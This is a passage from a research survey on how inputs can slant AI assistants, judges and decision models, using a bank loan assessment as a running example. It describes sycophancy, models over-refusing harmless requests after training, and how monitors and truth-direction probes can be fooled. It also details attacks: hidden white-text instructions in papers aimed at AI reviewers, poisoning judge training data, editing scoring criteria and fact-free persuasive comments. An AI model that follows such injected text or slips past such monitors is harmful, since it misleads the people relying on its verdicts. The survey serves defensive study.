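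*Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write the planted texts. Without these texts, 6% of answers from a system using Qwen3 8B had a negative tone, and *Confundo* raised that share more than either of two earlier methods did. Tone is a poor measure of opinion, though, because an answer in favour of banning a dangerous product may sound just as negative as an answer against a useful one.

There is some evidence that such slants affect readers' opinions. Wu and Saxena report that Topic-FlipRAG, one of the methods *Confundo* outperformed, had a significant effect on users' opinions in experiments.

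### What each attack needs to know

The attacks differ much more in what they require than in how ordinary the result looks.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pixels | Weights of the target or a similar model, and sample answers |
| Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues | Pixels | Public image encoders |
| Sharma and colleagues | The user's question | The target's answers, at a minimum |
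| Wan and colleagues | Supporting evidence | Any capable language model |
| Yang and colleagues | Documents in a collection | A way to add documents |

An attacker can use a model's weights without understanding its internals. The first attack in the table used the weights to calculate which pixel changes would make the sample answers more likely. The calculation runs through every layer, but nobody has to know what any activation represents. The second attack doesn't require that knowledge either, because it gets its target activations by running another picture or a phrase through the encoder.

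Even access to the model's weights did not always help. Sharma and colleagues compared several ways of rewording questions for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often each made a faithful answer unfaithful.

| Information used | Financial documents | General topics | Documents that contradict common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| Answers only | 17% | 14% | 32% |
| Probabilities of the next token | 34% | 20% | 61% |

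The method with the most access to the model did worst, but it could only swap individual words, while the other two had a language model rewrite the whole question. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much fluent rewriting helps than of how much access to the weights helps. Liang and colleagues got a similar result with their exam questions, where a search guided by the weights mostly produced gibberish and did worse than the original wording.

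### What interpretability could add

An attacker might study a model's internals to control its conclusion more precisely. The best support is Akar's German experiment, where aiming for steered activations worked better than aiming for a particular sentence. But Zhang and colleagues got Republican or Democratic answers at will with sample answers, without needing to find a political direction inside the model. The construction firm could also write sample answers that call its debts manageable. Interpretability would be more useful for a slant that is hard to illustrate with sample answers, such as making the model slightly readier to agree, although nobody has shown this with an ordinary input.

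Speed is a more modest benefit. Zhang and colleagues needed 1 to 3.5 hours of computing for each picture. Zini and colleagues reduced the computation by running only the image encoder, which contained 1.6% to 18% of each model's parameters. To do this, they needed only to know how the model is put together. Revising false evidence takes only a few exchanges between language models, so there is less time to save.

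Attackers do not seem to need knowledge of a model's internals to make an input look ordinary. Language models already write fluent questions and credible evidence, while searches guided by a model's weights tend to produce strange text. Knowing the internals could matter more if the bank monitors its model's activations with a probe. The probe's readings do not appear in the model's answer, so the attacker would need a copy of the model to check whether a document triggers the probe. None of these experiments tried to evade a probe.

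The strongest evidence is about how reliably these inputs work when the attacker doesn't know the question. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that open models gave a fixed reply, such as a refusal, but the alterations often failed when someone asked a new question. The models' attention heads showed that the reply drew mainly on the picture when the attack succeeded, but not when it failed. They then searched for pictures that produced the reply and also kept the model's attention on the picture.

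With questions unrelated to the picture, the success rate rose from 3.5% to 95.7% in InternVL-2.5 and from 24% to 67% in LLaVA-1.5. The new method also changed how the search proceeded, which may explain part of the gain. But the improvement was much larger for new questions than for the original one, as one would expect if attention were the cause.

Here someone looked inside a model, found out why an attack failed and fixed the attack. But the fix works by making the model pay less attention to the user's question, and corrupting a judgment requires the model to answer that question. An attacker would have to find a pattern that preserves the slant and still lets the question shape the answer.

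The experiment also assumed full access to the target, and findings about one model's internals may not apply to another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared altered pictures with changes made directly to the activations of image classifiers. The altered pictures could fool other classifiers, but the activation changes had little or no effect on them. The activation changes transferred best at the first layer the researchers tested.

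Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues offer a related explanation for their success with commercial models. Different encoders seem to represent the basic appearance of things in similar ways, so a picture that misleads one often misleads another. They note that pictures designed to jailbreak a model or give it hidden instructions transfer much less reliably. A tendency to agree with the user, or to call debts manageable, probably depends more on the language model than on the encoder. An attacker exploiting such a tendency would therefore need the bank's exact model more than one who only wanted to make a cheap watch look like a Rolex.

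## How easily are the verdicts of AI judges and decision systems moved?

Suppose the bank also has an AI judge that reads each loan file and scores it from 1 to 10. Researchers have measured attacks on judges more precisely than attacks on written analysis, such as the assistant's page, because they can compare two scores instead of having to decide what a fair page would have contained. The attacks on judges have success rates from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model, the attack and what counts as success.

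### Counting changed verdicts

An attack on a judge succeeds if it changes the verdict while the substance stays the same. Suppose the judge rejects 40 of 100 loan applications from firms, and an expert agrees with all 40 rejections. Each rejected firm then adds a sentence that gives no information about its finances, and the judge approves 12 of the 40. The success rate is 12/40, or 30%. If the judge reverses 2 of the 40 rejections when it rereads the original files, about 5 of those 30 percentage points may be due to chance.

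The count is harder when the added text also improves the application. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, introduced a benchmark called RobustJudge that subtracts any change in quality from the change in score:

shift = (s′ − s)/10 − (e′ − e)

Here s and s′ are the judge's scores out of 10 before and after the attack, and e and e′ measure the answer's quality from 0 to 1. For most tasks, the quality measure comes from comparing the answer with a reference answer. If the score rises from 5 to 7 and the quality from 0.50 to 0.55, the shift is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15.

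RobustJudge counts an attack on a score as successful whenever the shift is above zero, which is a lenient threshold. For example, if a sentence of nonsense lowers the measured quality from 0.50 to 0.48 and the judge keeps its score at 5, the shift is 0.02 and the attack counts as a success, even though the nonsense did not change the score. The size of the shift is therefore more informative than the success rate.

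### Fifteen attacks on 13 judges

Li, Xu and colleagues tested 15 attacks and eight defences on 13 models acting as judges. They gave the judges deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation, summarising and mathematics, and used the attacks to try to raise a poor answer's score or make the judge prefer it to a good one.

The most effective attack combined several kinds of injected instruction. On translations, it succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge scored a single answer. When comparing two answers, the judge failed to choose the good one 51.1% of the time. Choosing at random would fail 50% of the time, and the 51.1% includes comparisons that the judge would have got wrong without the attack.

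On average, seven attacks succeeded against GPT-5 82.8% of the time, but they shifted its scores by only 0.12, or about one point out of ten. Against the open model gpt-oss-120B, they succeeded 92.1% of the time and shifted scores by 0.26. Models trained specifically as judges were not consistently more robust, and neither were models that reason at length.

The judges' failure rates under attack varied widely by task. In comparisons, they failed to choose the good answer 74.0% of the time for summaries of computer code and 69.6% for summaries of text, averaged over three attacks and four judges. The rates were between 28% and 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Superficial impressions can more easily decide the verdict on summaries, which can be better in one respect and worse in another, than on mathematical answers, which are right or wrong.

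The judge's standing instructions mattered just as much. The table shows how often two models, given each of three widely used sets of instructions, failed to choose the better translation under the same attack.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% |

The Arena-Hard instructions were the worst of the three for Mistral and the best for Llama. Li, Xu and colleagues then replaced parts of these instructions one at a time, which reduced Mistral's rate from 96.3% to 14.2% and raised Llama's from zero to 1.7%. The bank therefore can't learn how robust its judge is from somebody else's test of the same model, and neither can an attacker who has the weights but not the bank's instructions.

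Li, Xu and colleagues also tested two versions of a commercial judge on Alibaba Cloud. Ready-made attacks changed the scores very little, and a search guided by the returned scores produced no stable increase. They then added long, irrelevant text of varying length to a single flawed answer. The standard version's overall score ranged from about 4 to 8, while the premium version's fell to about 1 at some lengths and reached about 8 at another. Because the scores jumped up and down as the length changed, an attacker who couldn't see them would not know which length to choose and might lower the score.

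### Instructions, biases and searches

These attacks work for different reasons. The submitted text may contain an instruction that the judge follows, or it may exploit a bias the judge already has, such as a preference for longer answers. The attacker may also have tested many versions of the text on a model and kept the one that scored best. Such a search can also improve an instruction or find a bias, so the causes often overlap.

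The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) selected 45 of the 863 works it screened, and only nine of the 45 are about attacks on judges or through them. In one, injected instructions succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on open models and 27% to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old. In another, which exploited a bias, judges accepted wrong answers up to 80% of the time when the answer was little more than a punctuation mark or a stock phrase for opening a piece of reasoning.

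JudgeDeceiver, the clearest example of a search in the survey, uses a model's weights to calculate which text would make a judge choose the attacker's answer. It succeeded 89% to 99% of the time. Other researchers searched using a small open model and found phrases as short as four words that also raised the scores from larger models, including GPT-3.5.

Two further attacks corrupt the judge before it sees any submission. Poisoning 1% of a judge's training data roughly tripled the scores it gave the attacker's answers. Editing only the written scoring criteria reduced a judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions by up to 27.9%, while the judge still did well on the benchmark meant to validate it. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria as better written than the originals. The construction firm has no access to the training data or the criteria, but a consultant who drafts the bank's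 lending criteria could carry out the second attack.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

Researchers have already tried to sway AI peer reviewers with injected instructions. In 2025, *Nature* and other outlets reported that researchers had hidden text in their papers, often white on a white background, telling any AI reviewer to be positive. They had reason to expect AI reviewers, since more than half of researchers in a *Nature* survey said they used AI tools when reviewing. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now treats hiding such instructions as research misconduct.

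Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested this by having 12 models review 898 papers from two large conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, with and without a hidden instruction. They altered the font so that a human saw a harmless notice where the model read the instruction. The table covers papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction.

| Model | Score rose | Score rose to 8 or more |
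|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 1.8% |

Even GPT-5.4's 9.5% may include some ordinary variation between reviews. The position of the inserted text also mattered. In Gemini 3 Flash's reviews of one year's papers, an instruction at the end raised 91% of the low scores, more than an instruction anywhere else did. Akar's German text also worked better at the end of a message than before it.

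Li, Xiong and colleagues also report that the hidden instruction reduced the number of negative points in many reviews, including 39% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, whose scores rarely rose. This figure is hard to interpret because, if the number of negative points varies at random between reviews, it will fall in a large share of cases without any attack.

Results in other experiments ranged from no effect to complete success. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reports that simple hidden instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models recommended over 95% of papers without them. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found only a modest rise in scores. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports no clear benefit from adding an instruction like those found in real papers to two manuscripts,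 because the model already gave both an average score of 8 or more without it and still listed weaknesses with it. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found that hidden instructions made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism.

Much of the disagreement comes from how generous the judges were to begin with. An attacker has little to gain when a judge already approves nearly everything, so Li, Xiong and colleagues looked only at low scores. An instruction to be positive may have less effect if the bank's analyst asks for the strongest reasons to refuse the loan, although Lin reports this only from informal testing.

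### Medical decisions

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines instructions that specify the error, whereas a hidden request for a positive review asks for a general slant. The models it tests read notes about a patient and suggest drugs, choose tests, or say whether the patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine. The attacker's instructions tell the model to add two named drugs whatever the patient's condition, request a series of scans, or argue that the vaccine would be harmful. The same patient notes can be run with and without these instructions, so any difference in the advice is due to the attack.

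The attacker in this experiment adds text to the model's standing instructions, which a patient or a supplier normally can't access. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* points out that a compromised plug-in or search tool could insert such text without the user's knowledge, and that the text could be fabricated clinical evidence instead of an order. In the trial with doctors in Pakistan, the researchers wrote the errors into the advice themselves, whereas an attacker would have to get the model to produce them.

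### Style and labels

An attacker can exploit a judge's biases without inserting any instruction that a filter could detect. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, started with good answers and applied eight kinds of stylistic change, such as making an answer longer or altering its tone. Their program made one change at a time, checked the judge's score, and learned which changes raised that judge's scores. It had 25 attempts per answer and no access to the judge's weights.

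Scores from five judges rose by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale. Injected instructions raised them by no more than 1.3 points, but each instruction had only one attempt. When the judges reviewed research papers, DeepSeek-R1's average score rose from 5.67 to 7.63 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 5.28 to 7.44, while o3-mini's rose by only about a quarter of a point.

Most of the gain did not depend on learning a judge's preferences. With DeepSeek-R1, choosing the stylistic changes at random raised the average score to 7.31, and repeatedly polishing the text for clarity raised it to 6.84. Both methods also kept the best of many attempts, so they benefited from any luck in the scoring. The construction firm could get much of the effect legitimately by hiring a good editor.

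It is also unclear how much the substance of the answers changed. A language model rated most of the altered answers as over 90% similar in meaning to the originals, but a longer answer may explain something the shorter one left out. However, the method also worked on factual questions, where style should not matter.

The judges shared some preferences, including for longer answers and italics, but differed on others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B rewarded special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them. Answers tuned to one judge often didn't score well with another. Correcting the scores for simple features such as length and headings hardly reduced the gain, so the judges must also have been responding to something less obvious.

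A label can change a judge's verdict even if the text stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program. They then swapped the labels that said which was which, or added a meaningless but official-looking badge. Both the verdicts and the explanations changed with the labels, so the reasons a judge gives for its score may be reasons that fit the label. Making the judge record its evidence before choosing reduced the effect considerably.

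### Same facts, different decision

In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a typed decision model designed to make decisions without writing any text. Software sends it a description of a case and a question with a fixed form of answer, and Jev returns a probability of "yes", a choice from a list, or a score. A company might use a model like this to route complaints or to decide whether an AI agent may run a command. An attacker can't make Jev produce text but can still try to change its decisions.

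Most attacks on such models add information, such as a forged policy or a false audit opinion. A model that changes its decision after reading new evidence may be behaving sensibly. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, removed this ambiguity by allowing the attacker to add only comments that contain no new facts about the case. They write the correct decision as

D* = R(F)

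where F is the facts of the case and R the rule that the question applies to them. If a comment changes neither F nor R, the correct decision stays the same. A model that was right before the comment and changes its mind afterwards must then be wrong.

The attacker could add up to ten short comments to each case, and the software labelled every one as external. A language model wrote them using four kinds of argument. It could reinterpret a fact already in the record, add a step of reasoning, suggest another way to read the criterion, or present a wrong answer as the better-supported one. In the loan case, the model might write that breaking a loan's terms is different from missing a payment and so is weak evidence about whether the firm can pay.

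A second model, which was not given the right answer, rejected any comment that stated a new fact, contradicted the record, claimed authority or told the decision model what to answer. The search tested the remaining comments on the decision model and built on whichever moved it furthest towards a wrong answer. The attacker needed to see the decision model's output probabilities or scores, but not its weights.

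Wang, Chi and Jiang took 100 cases from each of three standard datasets and attacked the 216 that Jev answered correctly. They counted a change only if it passed the decision boundary by a clear margin. A separate model then checked the successful comments for new facts.

| Task | Correct decisions attacked | Changed | Changed, with no new facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 91 | 22.0% | 17.6% |
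| Choices that depend on a long story | 67 | 65.7% | 59.7% |
| Rating the sentiment of a film review | 58 | 19.0% | 15.5% |
| All | 216 | 34.7% | 30.1% |

Simply repeating the question changed 1.4% of the decisions. When Wang, Chi and Jiang queried the model five more times with the successful comments, 72 of the 75 changed decisions were wrong every time. Five other decision models were easier to move, and their decisions changed in 47% to 67% of the cases tested.

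Among the earlier attacks, JevOut had the highest raw success rate, changing 56.6% of Jev's decisions, but 99 of its 125 successes added new facts. Only 10.9% of all its attempts passed the check. A note that only named a wrong answer changed half of the decisions about long stories but none of the yes/no decisions, so changing those required an argument.

Using the four kinds of argument mattered more than searching for the best one. In a smaller test of 59 cases, the attack changed 21 decisions with the four kinds of argument, but only five when the writing model was simply asked to be persuasive. Choosing among the four at random worked as well as learning which was best. A stronger writing model raised the success rate, measured after checking, from 34% to 58%, so the main results probably understate what a capable attacker could do.

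The weak point in the reasoning is the rule, R, because the most effective comments suggested another reading of the criterion and so arguably changed R. Saying that the firm can "afford" a loan, for example, might mean that it can pay the interest or that it can repay the whole sum, and a comment that favours one reading is not obviously a trick. But the attack changed 20 of 58 decisions with such comments and still changed 15 without them.

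Two people also checked a sample of cases in which three attacks had succeeded. Neither found a command or a claim of authority in any case, and they never agreed that a comment produced by Wang, Chi and Jiang's method contained a new fact. But they hardly agreed on whether the added text should change the correct decision. Their agreement was 0.08, barely above chance, and clearer instructions raised it only to 0.14. The claim that these decisions became wrong therefore rests on the definition and the datasets' answer keys, not on human agreement about each case.

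### Deciding again without the outsiders

Wang, Chi and Jiang's defence, the Provenance Gate, depends on who wrote each piece of text. It works in four steps:

1. The software marks every entry as coming from an authorised source, such as a named reviewer, or an unauthorised one, such as an anonymous commenter.
2. It asks the model for a decision based only on the original record and the authorised entries.
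3. It uses that decision. If the decision based on all the entries is different, the software reports a possible attack.
4. If an authorised entry changed the decision, the model also has to say whether that entry changed the facts or the rule. A change of rule goes to a person.

The gate blocked all 75 successful attacks on Jev and needed at most one extra query. Four defences that told the model to distrust the comments, or marked them as untrusted, blocked 41% to 57% of the same attacks. When Wang, Chi and Jiang reran the attack against those four defences, its success fell by only 24% to 38%, because the attack could search for comments that got past them.

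An attacker's comment cannot change the gate's decision, because the gate does not use the comment to make it. The decision can still be wrong. The gate also blocks corrections from outsiders who have spotted a real mistake, at least until an authorised reviewer takes up the point. In a separate test, the gate accepted every legitimate change of fact with Jev but held up 45.5% of them with the smallest model, which often misclassified a new fact as a new rule.

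The gate would help the bank if strangers could attach comments to a loan file, but it would not help against the construction firm, which wrote the annual report that serves as the record. The model would have nothing to assess if the bank marked the report as unauthorised, but trusting the report would let any slant in it through the gate.

### Rules and overall judgments

Jev was easiest to mislead about long stories, where no single sentence settles the answer. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between tasks when they tested Jev, five language models and two safety classifiers. In one task, the judge checked requests against a list of harms. Eight attempts to forge parts of Jev's input failed to make it allow any request it had blocked. In another, the judge had to recognise phishing emails from the combination of sender, links,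 urgency and tone. When forged entries stated that an earlier check had cleared the email, Jev let through 19% to 29% of the emails it had previously flagged. Forgeries that only claimed authority did not work.

This fits the idea that a clear rule protects a judge, but Jev's phishing verdicts may also have been easy to change because many were close to the decision boundary. Even without an attack, Jev caught only 62% of the phishing emails. Phishing was also the only task of its kind in the study.

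Some judges' verdicts could also be changed on the rule-based task. Adding one sentence that asked only why someone might make a harmful request, for a teaching slide, got 56% of blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra and 9% past Jev. Some of those verdicts may be reasonable, since the sentence changes what the user is asking for.

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had 14 decision models and several language models choose the better of two answers, then added a note to the worse answer, addressed to the judge. The table shows some of the results alongside each model's accuracy on LLMBar, a standard test for judges.

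| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury-Decide | 88.5% | 49.0% |
| DReX-Max | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| Jev 1.14 | 87.4% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 91.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B without reasoning | 67.3% | 77.3% |

Mercury-Decide and DReX-Max were almost equally accurate, but the note reversed half of one model's correct verdicts and none of the other's. The low rates for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 are reassuring about crude injected instructions, but they are little evidence of how the models would respond to comments like Wang, Chi and Jiang's, which contain no instruction.

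### From verdicts to written analysis

Most of these attacks needed only the judge's answers, or not even those. A few, including JudgeDeceiver, used model weights, but only to calculate which wording would work. None of the attacks used a truth direction, a probe or a steering vector. In RobustJudge, the attacks that used weights transferred poorly to other judges and did worse than fixed instructions that anyone could write.

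The loan assessment resembles the tasks on which judges were easiest to move, because it combines many facts and has no fixed rule. But a judge's score is easier to corrupt than a written assessment in two respects. A corrupted answer must both serve the attacker and be an appropriate response to the question, and any score from 1 to 10 is an appropriate response. A small push can also move a score across a threshold and turn a refusal into an approval, while in a written assessment it might only change "strained" to "manageable" in one sentence.

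Peer review is the closest case to the analyst's, because the model writes a full review as well as giving a score. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues found that hidden instructions raised the scores, but the reviews still discussed almost the same strengths and weaknesses in the same vocabulary. If the bank's assistant reacted the same way, it would still mention the broken loan terms, and an analyst who read the whole page could reject its conclusion.

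## What protects a system whose judgments matter?

The construction firm's annual report passed several points where a defence could have acted before the analyst read the assistant's page. The developer could have trained the model to ignore misleading cues. The bank could have monitored the model's activations, run the report again with a section removed, or asked a second model. Researchers have measured most of these defences, and each helps under some conditions, but most of the tests used attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

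### Training a model to ignore cues

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that they like answer A. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two versions. In the output version, the model answers a plain question and is then trained to give the same answer when the question includes a cue, so nobody has to write the training answers.

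The activation version trains the model to compute the same thing in both cases. It minimises

loss = average of ‖h(cued) − h(plain)‖²

where h(plain) is the original model's activation for the plain question and h(cued) is the activation of the model in training for the question with the cue. The average covers every layer and all the tokens that follow the cue. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, if h(plain) is (3, 1) and h(cued) is (1, 2), the loss is 2² + 1² = 5, and training pushes it towards zero.

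The table shows how often three models avoided choosing a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The open models gained about 10 points or more, but Gemini, which was already the most resistant, gained 3 at most. No model's exam score fell by more than 2.5 points. The side effects were worse when Irpan and colleagues used the output version against jailbreaks. Gemini then answered only 73.1% of a set of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.1%.

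A user's hint is sometimes right, and a good defence would let the model keep using correct hints. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether four kinds of consistency training allow this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took questions the models got wrong without help and added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. Training reduced the influence of both by about the same amount. If the bank's assistant overlooked the broken loan terms and the analyst pointed them out, a model trained this way might be slower to accept the correction. Gupta and colleagues also tried training on the correct answers, but this mostly weakened the defence overall.

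The position of the hint mattered too. In training, the hint always came before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, the two methods that act on a model's internals removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. Training the output version with hints in four positions made it work at the end as well, but in Llama this halved its benefit when the hint came at the beginning. An attacker could therefore look for a position that the developer's training did not cover.

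Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well when there is no cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried seven methods on models they had deliberately made sycophantic. Only 25% of 174 training runs reduced the sycophancy. On average, the activation version raised it by 18.8 percentage points and the output version by 10. The training copies the model's own answers, so it reinforces any sycophancy already in them. When Africa and Mani started from Llama models that had already had standard training on human feedback, the average effect was close to zero. A bank that has unknowingly installed a tampered model can't rely on consistency training to repair it.

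Developers can also try to remove sycophancy from a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried this by deleting a direction for agreement with the user, with inconsistent results. On one set of questions, the share of cases in which a reward model changed a correct judgment to agree with the user fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. For another reward model on different questions, it rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

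### Protecting a model from bad training data

A bank might train its assistant further on old loan assessments, some of which flatter the borrower or the boss. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait from such data. Both deliberately bring out the trait during training. Preventative steering adds a persona vector for the trait to the model's activations, and inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the trait. Because this addition already supplies the trait, training does less to build it into the weights. The developer removes the vector or instruction after training.

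The main test used training data that taught Qwen2.5 7B to be "evil" and to write in capital letters, with the capitals standing in for a harmless skill. Without a defence, the model scored 91.9 out of 100 for evil. Preventative steering reduced this to 37.5 and inoculation prompting to 31.5, but with either defence the model wrote only about half of its text in capitals, compared with 99.4% without one. Stronger settings almost completely blocked the evil, but they also blocked the capitals. If a bank used such a defence, its assistant might learn less about assessing loans.

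How well inoculation protected against sycophancy depended heavily on whether the instruction varied. Undefended training produced a sycophancy score of 94.1. Inoculation with a single fixed instruction reduced it to an average of 5.6, but choosing at random from three instructions reduced it only to 41.1. Preventative steering did little to stop the same model from learning to hallucinate, reducing the hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0.

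The two defences differ most when a model already has the trait. Grant and colleagues continued training an evil model on evil data. Compared with no defence, preventative steering lowered the model's score by 61 points, and the three-instruction version of inoculation lowered it by less than one. Neither defence protects against a misleading annual report that arrives after training, because both have been switched off by then.

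### Reading what an input activates

Once the report reaches the assistant, a bank that runs its own copy of the model can inspect the activations, which might expose a problem that the input's wording doesn't reveal. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as intellectual honesty and overclaiming. They computed each vector in the usual way, from 1,000 stories for each side of the pair. Language models wrote the stories for about 48 cents per pair of concepts.

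The researchers then examined jailbreaks that add a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. By the last token before the answer, the gibberish had moved the model's activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content, disclosing secrets and gaming a reward. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

Steering the models away from those concepts also weakened the attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of Qwen3 8B's answers fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Steering with random vectors reduced it to 0.377, so part of the effect came from disturbing the model at all. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell only from 0.340 to 0.201. Steering caused almost no refusals of ordinary requests.

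A document that slants a loan assessment may be harder to detect than a jailbreak, because an honest annual report from a healthy firm may well activate "confidence", while a harmful request should not activate "disclosing secrets". Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading can also come from a related concept. When 1,036 concepts are monitored at once, some readings will shift for almost any document, so the bank would need to know which readings normal reports produce.

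Persona vectors can serve as monitors in the same way. The bank would measure how far the assistant's activations lie along a vector for sycophancy and investigate if the reading rose. But a reading may not match the model's behaviour. Grant and colleagues found that models trained with preventative steering and with inoculation were about equally evil, yet compared with the original model, the activations of the first had moved 7.0 units away from evil and those of the second 2.2 units towards it. Readings can also change with the task. When Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B impossible coding tasks, its readings for sycophancy and confirmation bias rose each time it ran the tests and fell when it went back to writing code. A single alarm threshold would therefore be too sensitive during testing or too lax during coding.

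### When a truth direction changes sides

Suppose the bank's monitor scores each of the assistant's statements along a truth direction and raises an alarm when the score is below zero. The false statement "the firm kept to its loan terms" normally scores −5, which triggers the alarm. But if the context reverses the direction, as the chakra conversation did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the same statement might score +5. The monitor would then raise no alarm for the false statement, but would raise one if the assistant correctly reported that the firm broke its terms.

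Checking the monitor during the conversation with general questions whose answers are known could miss an error about the loan, because in that experiment only the readings for the topic of the conversation reversed. The bank would need test questions about the firm itself, and if it already had reliable answers to those, it would have less need for the monitor.

### Running the same file twice

Testing the assistant's verdicts doesn't require access to its activations. Suppose a trigger raises the approval rate from 50% to 55%. Detecting this by comparing average rates takes about 1,560 files with the trigger and as many without. In a paired test, the bank runs each file both with and without the suspect element and looks only at the verdicts that change. Let b be the share of files that change from refusal to approval when the element is present, and c the share that change the other way.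 With the same limits on false alarms and misses as before, the number of files needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

The difference b − c is the rise in the approval rate, which is 5 percentage points in every row of this table.

| Refusal to approval (b) | Approval to refusal (c) | Files needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 150 |
| 6% | 1% | about 210 |
| 10% | 5% | about 460 |
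| 27.5% | 22.5% | about 1,560 |

Pairing helps because a strong firm gets approval in both runs and a weak one gets a refusal in both, so differences between borrowers cancel out. In the last row, the two verdicts on a file are no more alike than verdicts on two different firms, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. The second row is realistic for a stable judge, since repeating a question changed only 1.4% of Jev's decisions. Each file needs two runs, so 210 files take 420 runs, compared with about 3,120 for the unpaired test.

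If the bank doesn't know which element to suspect, it can remove each section of a report in turn and run the assistant again. A report with 40 sections would need 41 runs, including one on the full report. But removing an honest section can change the verdict too. For example, the assistant should become more favourable if the note about the broken loan terms is removed. The bank can therefore use a changed verdict to decide which section a person should read, but not as proof of tampering. An attacker could also spread the slant over the whole report, so that removing any one section makes little difference.

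The bank can vary the question instead of the file. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a common test for sycophancy that changes only the user's stated preference. The analyst could ask for one assessment after saying the firm is solid and another after saying she has doubts. Any difference between the two assessments comes from her stated opinion or from chance.

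The best way to detect bias may be to compare how a model treats two subjects that deserve equal treatment. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposing political subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered narrower criticisms. Either answer might seem reasonable to a reader who saw only that one. The bank could similarly give the assistant the same accounts under two company names, although this would reveal only a bias linked to the name.

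Phan and colleagues also used matching requests for training. They rewarded Qwen3 14B for balanced framing and, separately, for being helpful, because a model could otherwise look balanced by hedging every answer. Qwen's score for consistent framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%. GPT-5.5 also assigned these scores, but other judges ranked the models in the same order.

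### Estimating rare failures

A test with a few hundred runs can miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows that checking one answer per request can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

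Sampling that often is expensive, so the paper uses a method called importance sampling. It steers a copy of the model to make the failure more common, then corrects for the steering. The estimated failure rate is

rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The original model gives x with probability p(x), and the steered model gives it with probability q(x).

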